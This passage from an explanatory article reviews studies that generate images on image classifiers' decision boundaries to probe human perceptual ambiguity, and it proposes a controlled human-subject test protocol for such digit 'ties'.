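A follow-up experiment in the same paper suggests that fine-tuning a classifier on human answers, then searching for images it scores as ties, may help only modestly. Wei and colleagues tuned a separate network to each of 18 people and generated new images meant to make two particular people give different answers. The share of images on which the pair split between the two target digits rose by only about 3 percentage points compared with the first round. When they did split, the answers went in the intended direction about 12 percentage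 points more often. Each person had supplied only about 500 answers, so more data might help. Still, generating images that cause disagreement is harder than predicting disagreement on existing images, because a search can exploit the tuned network's remaining errors.

Fine-tuning also changes the classifier. A tie in the tuned network explains the tuned network, not the one somebody originally wanted to understand.

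### Faces and animals

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied uncertainty guidance to facial expressions such as anger and fear. They recruited 100 people, kept 66, and collected 22,450 answers to 1,678 images, or about 13 per image. Participants saw each face for 200 milliseconds and chose one of six emotions.

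Their rule for success required a more even split between the two target emotions. Each needed more than 25% of the answers, and together they needed more than 60%. With 13 answers, at least four people had to choose the less popular emotion. If people chose that emotion by mistake 3% of the time, fewer than one clear image in 1,000 would pass by chance. Success and bias together again came to nearly 80%. For one network, fine-tuning raised the correlation between the entropy of its predictions and that of people's answers from 0.26 to 0.85.

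However, the network may not have given the two target emotions equal probabilities on these faces. Deng and colleagues adjusted a compressed description of the image, and a second model then generated a picture from it, a step that involved considerable randomness. They kept pictures on which the network's activation for each target emotion was higher than on 75% of ordinary photographs, even if the two activations were unequal. People also disagree about many ordinary photographs of faces, so without the same test on those, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from aiming at the boundary.

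Wei and colleagues extended their method to nine groups of animals from ImageNet, using controversial guidance. They found it easier to make people disagree about these pictures than about digits. The most successful pairs included frog and turtle, crab and insect, and bird and monkey. Here too, a second model generated the picture after the guidance had finished.

### Clear pictures on which classifiers disagree

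Visible features tend to drive robust classifiers' answers, so these classifiers might be a better guide to which images people find ambiguous. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used a GAN to generate 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers disagreed, for example with one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, and each image received ten answers.

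Ten people judged each image, and they mostly agreed. The majority answer among nine of them matched the tenth person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. Each classifier matched people on about 50% of the images made to target it, even when all ten people agreed.

That 50% is partly due to arithmetic. When two classifiers give opposite answers and a person must pick one of them, exactly one classifier matches the person, so the four rates must average 50%. One classifier could still have matched people far more often than the others, but none did. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. These matched individual people 67% of the time, while two people matched each other 81% of the time. Disagreement between classifiers, even robust ones, is a weak sign that a picture is ambiguous.

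*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* reports that human assessors usually found its near-boundary images valid and still saw the original class. Software testers often want this result, because such an image exposes a weakness in the classifier and its correct label is known. But the image fails as an explanation of the boundary, because it doesn't look ambiguous to people.

### Small changes can sway people

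People are slightly sensitive to small changes in an image. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. One version had been altered to make networks favour "cat" and the other to make them favour a different class. When no pixel changed by more than two grey levels, people chose the expected version 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that was not used to make the images chose it 85% of the time.

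The effect is real but tiny, and it appears when people have to compare two versions of an image. Participants who saw a single image made few mistakes about its class, even with changes of up to 16 grey levels. A forced comparison can therefore give a statistically significant result for an image with equal class probabilities that nobody would call ambiguous.

Larger changes can alter how people classify an image when a robust network guides them. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs by a Euclidean distance of up to 30 (two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart). When a robust network guided the change, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original class. When the network steered the image toward a chosen class, people picked that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.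 Changes of the same size from an ordinary network barely affected people's answers.

A distance of 30 is about 20 grey levels per input, so these changes are small only compared with the difference between two photographs. The invisible tie in the corgi example had a distance of 1.3. Gaziv and colleagues also changed some images towards two classes at once, such as frog and bird, and people could often recognise both. Robust classifiers are therefore a promising place to look for ties that people can see, but this helps only if the robust classifier is the one that needs explaining.

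### A test to run

Suppose a method turns images of a 3 into ties between 3 and 7. The following test needs 160 people.

Take 20 clear 3s, chosen before looking at their ties, and prepare four versions of each:

- the original
- the tied image
- the generator's output without the classifier's gradient
- the original with the tie's change flipped left to right before adding it

The flipped change, a control that Veerabadran and colleagues used, has the same size and texture as the real one but falls in the wrong places. (A method without a generator doesn't need the third version, and 120 people are then enough.)

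Each person should see only one version of each 3, so that nobody has already seen the clear original of a tied image. Each person should also see 20 ordinary digits, two of each class, with all 40 images in random order. Dividing the versions evenly gives 40 answers per image.

A good test lets people choose from all ten digits and "not a digit", without a time limit, because the options offered strongly affect the answers. Dujmović and colleagues showed people strange images that a network classified confidently and offered four labels for each. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other three were random, but only 28.5% when the others shared visible features with the image. Chance was 25%. Offering only "3" and "7" would similarly make an unreadable scribble look like a tie. Asking whether each answer was certain, hesitating or a guess, as Reznik and colleagues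 did, also helps, because an even split made up of guesses suggests an illegible image.

The ordinary digits serve as attention checks. Experimenters should exclude and replace anyone who gets more than two of the 20 wrong. Someone who guesses on 30% of trials would pass only about 6% of the time. Wei and colleagues' looser cut-off allowed three errors on ten clear digits.

Write down the decision rule before collecting any answers. For 40 answers per tied image, it could be:

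| Answers | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| At least 10 for "3", at least 10 for "7", and at least 32 for the two together | People see the ambiguity |
| At least 34 for "3" | People still see the original digit |
| At least 34 for "7" | The image has become a 7 |
| Anything else | No conclusion |

Under this rule, a clear 3 would pass only about 0.5% of the time, even if 10% of the answers were careless "7"s. An image that 65% of people see as a 3 and 35% see as a 7 would pass about 94% of the time. The original image must also get at least 34 answers of "3", and neither control may pass. If the generator's unguided output splits people just as evenly, the classifier did not cause the ambiguity.

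A double exposure of a 3 and a 7 could pass this part, so the test needs a separate question about what changed. After the 40 digits, each person sees ten pairs of images side by side at normal size. Five pairs show the original and its tied version, and the other five show the original and a control, the version with the flipped change. People describe any difference in their own words. Two readers who don't know which pair is which then judge whether each description names a feature that separates a 3 from a 7, such as a fading lower curve. "There is a faint 7 on top" would not count. Each pair gets 40 descriptions, and a reasonable requirement is that at least 20 name the same feature for the tied image and at most four do so for its control.

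The session should take about 15 minutes. At the $12 an hour that Reznik and colleagues paid, 160 people would cost $480, plus replacements and the recruiting platform's fees. A small pilot is worth the extra money. Reznik and colleagues used a pilot to set their exclusion rules, then applied them unchanged and lost only four of 64 participants. The write-up should give results for all 20 ties, including the failures.

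If people still see a 3 in most of the ties, the next thing to test is the strip of images that continues past the tie. Hu and colleagues located the point where people switch between duck and rabbit by fitting an S-shaped curve to their answers:

$$P(\text{rabbit}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\alpha - \alpha_0)}},$$

where α is the position in the series, α₀ the position at which half of the answers are "rabbit", and β the steepness of the switch. For the digits, let α be 0 at the original 3 and 1 at the classifier's tie. If people's answers cross 50% at 1.6, the image there is ambiguous to people, but the classifier has already switched to "7".
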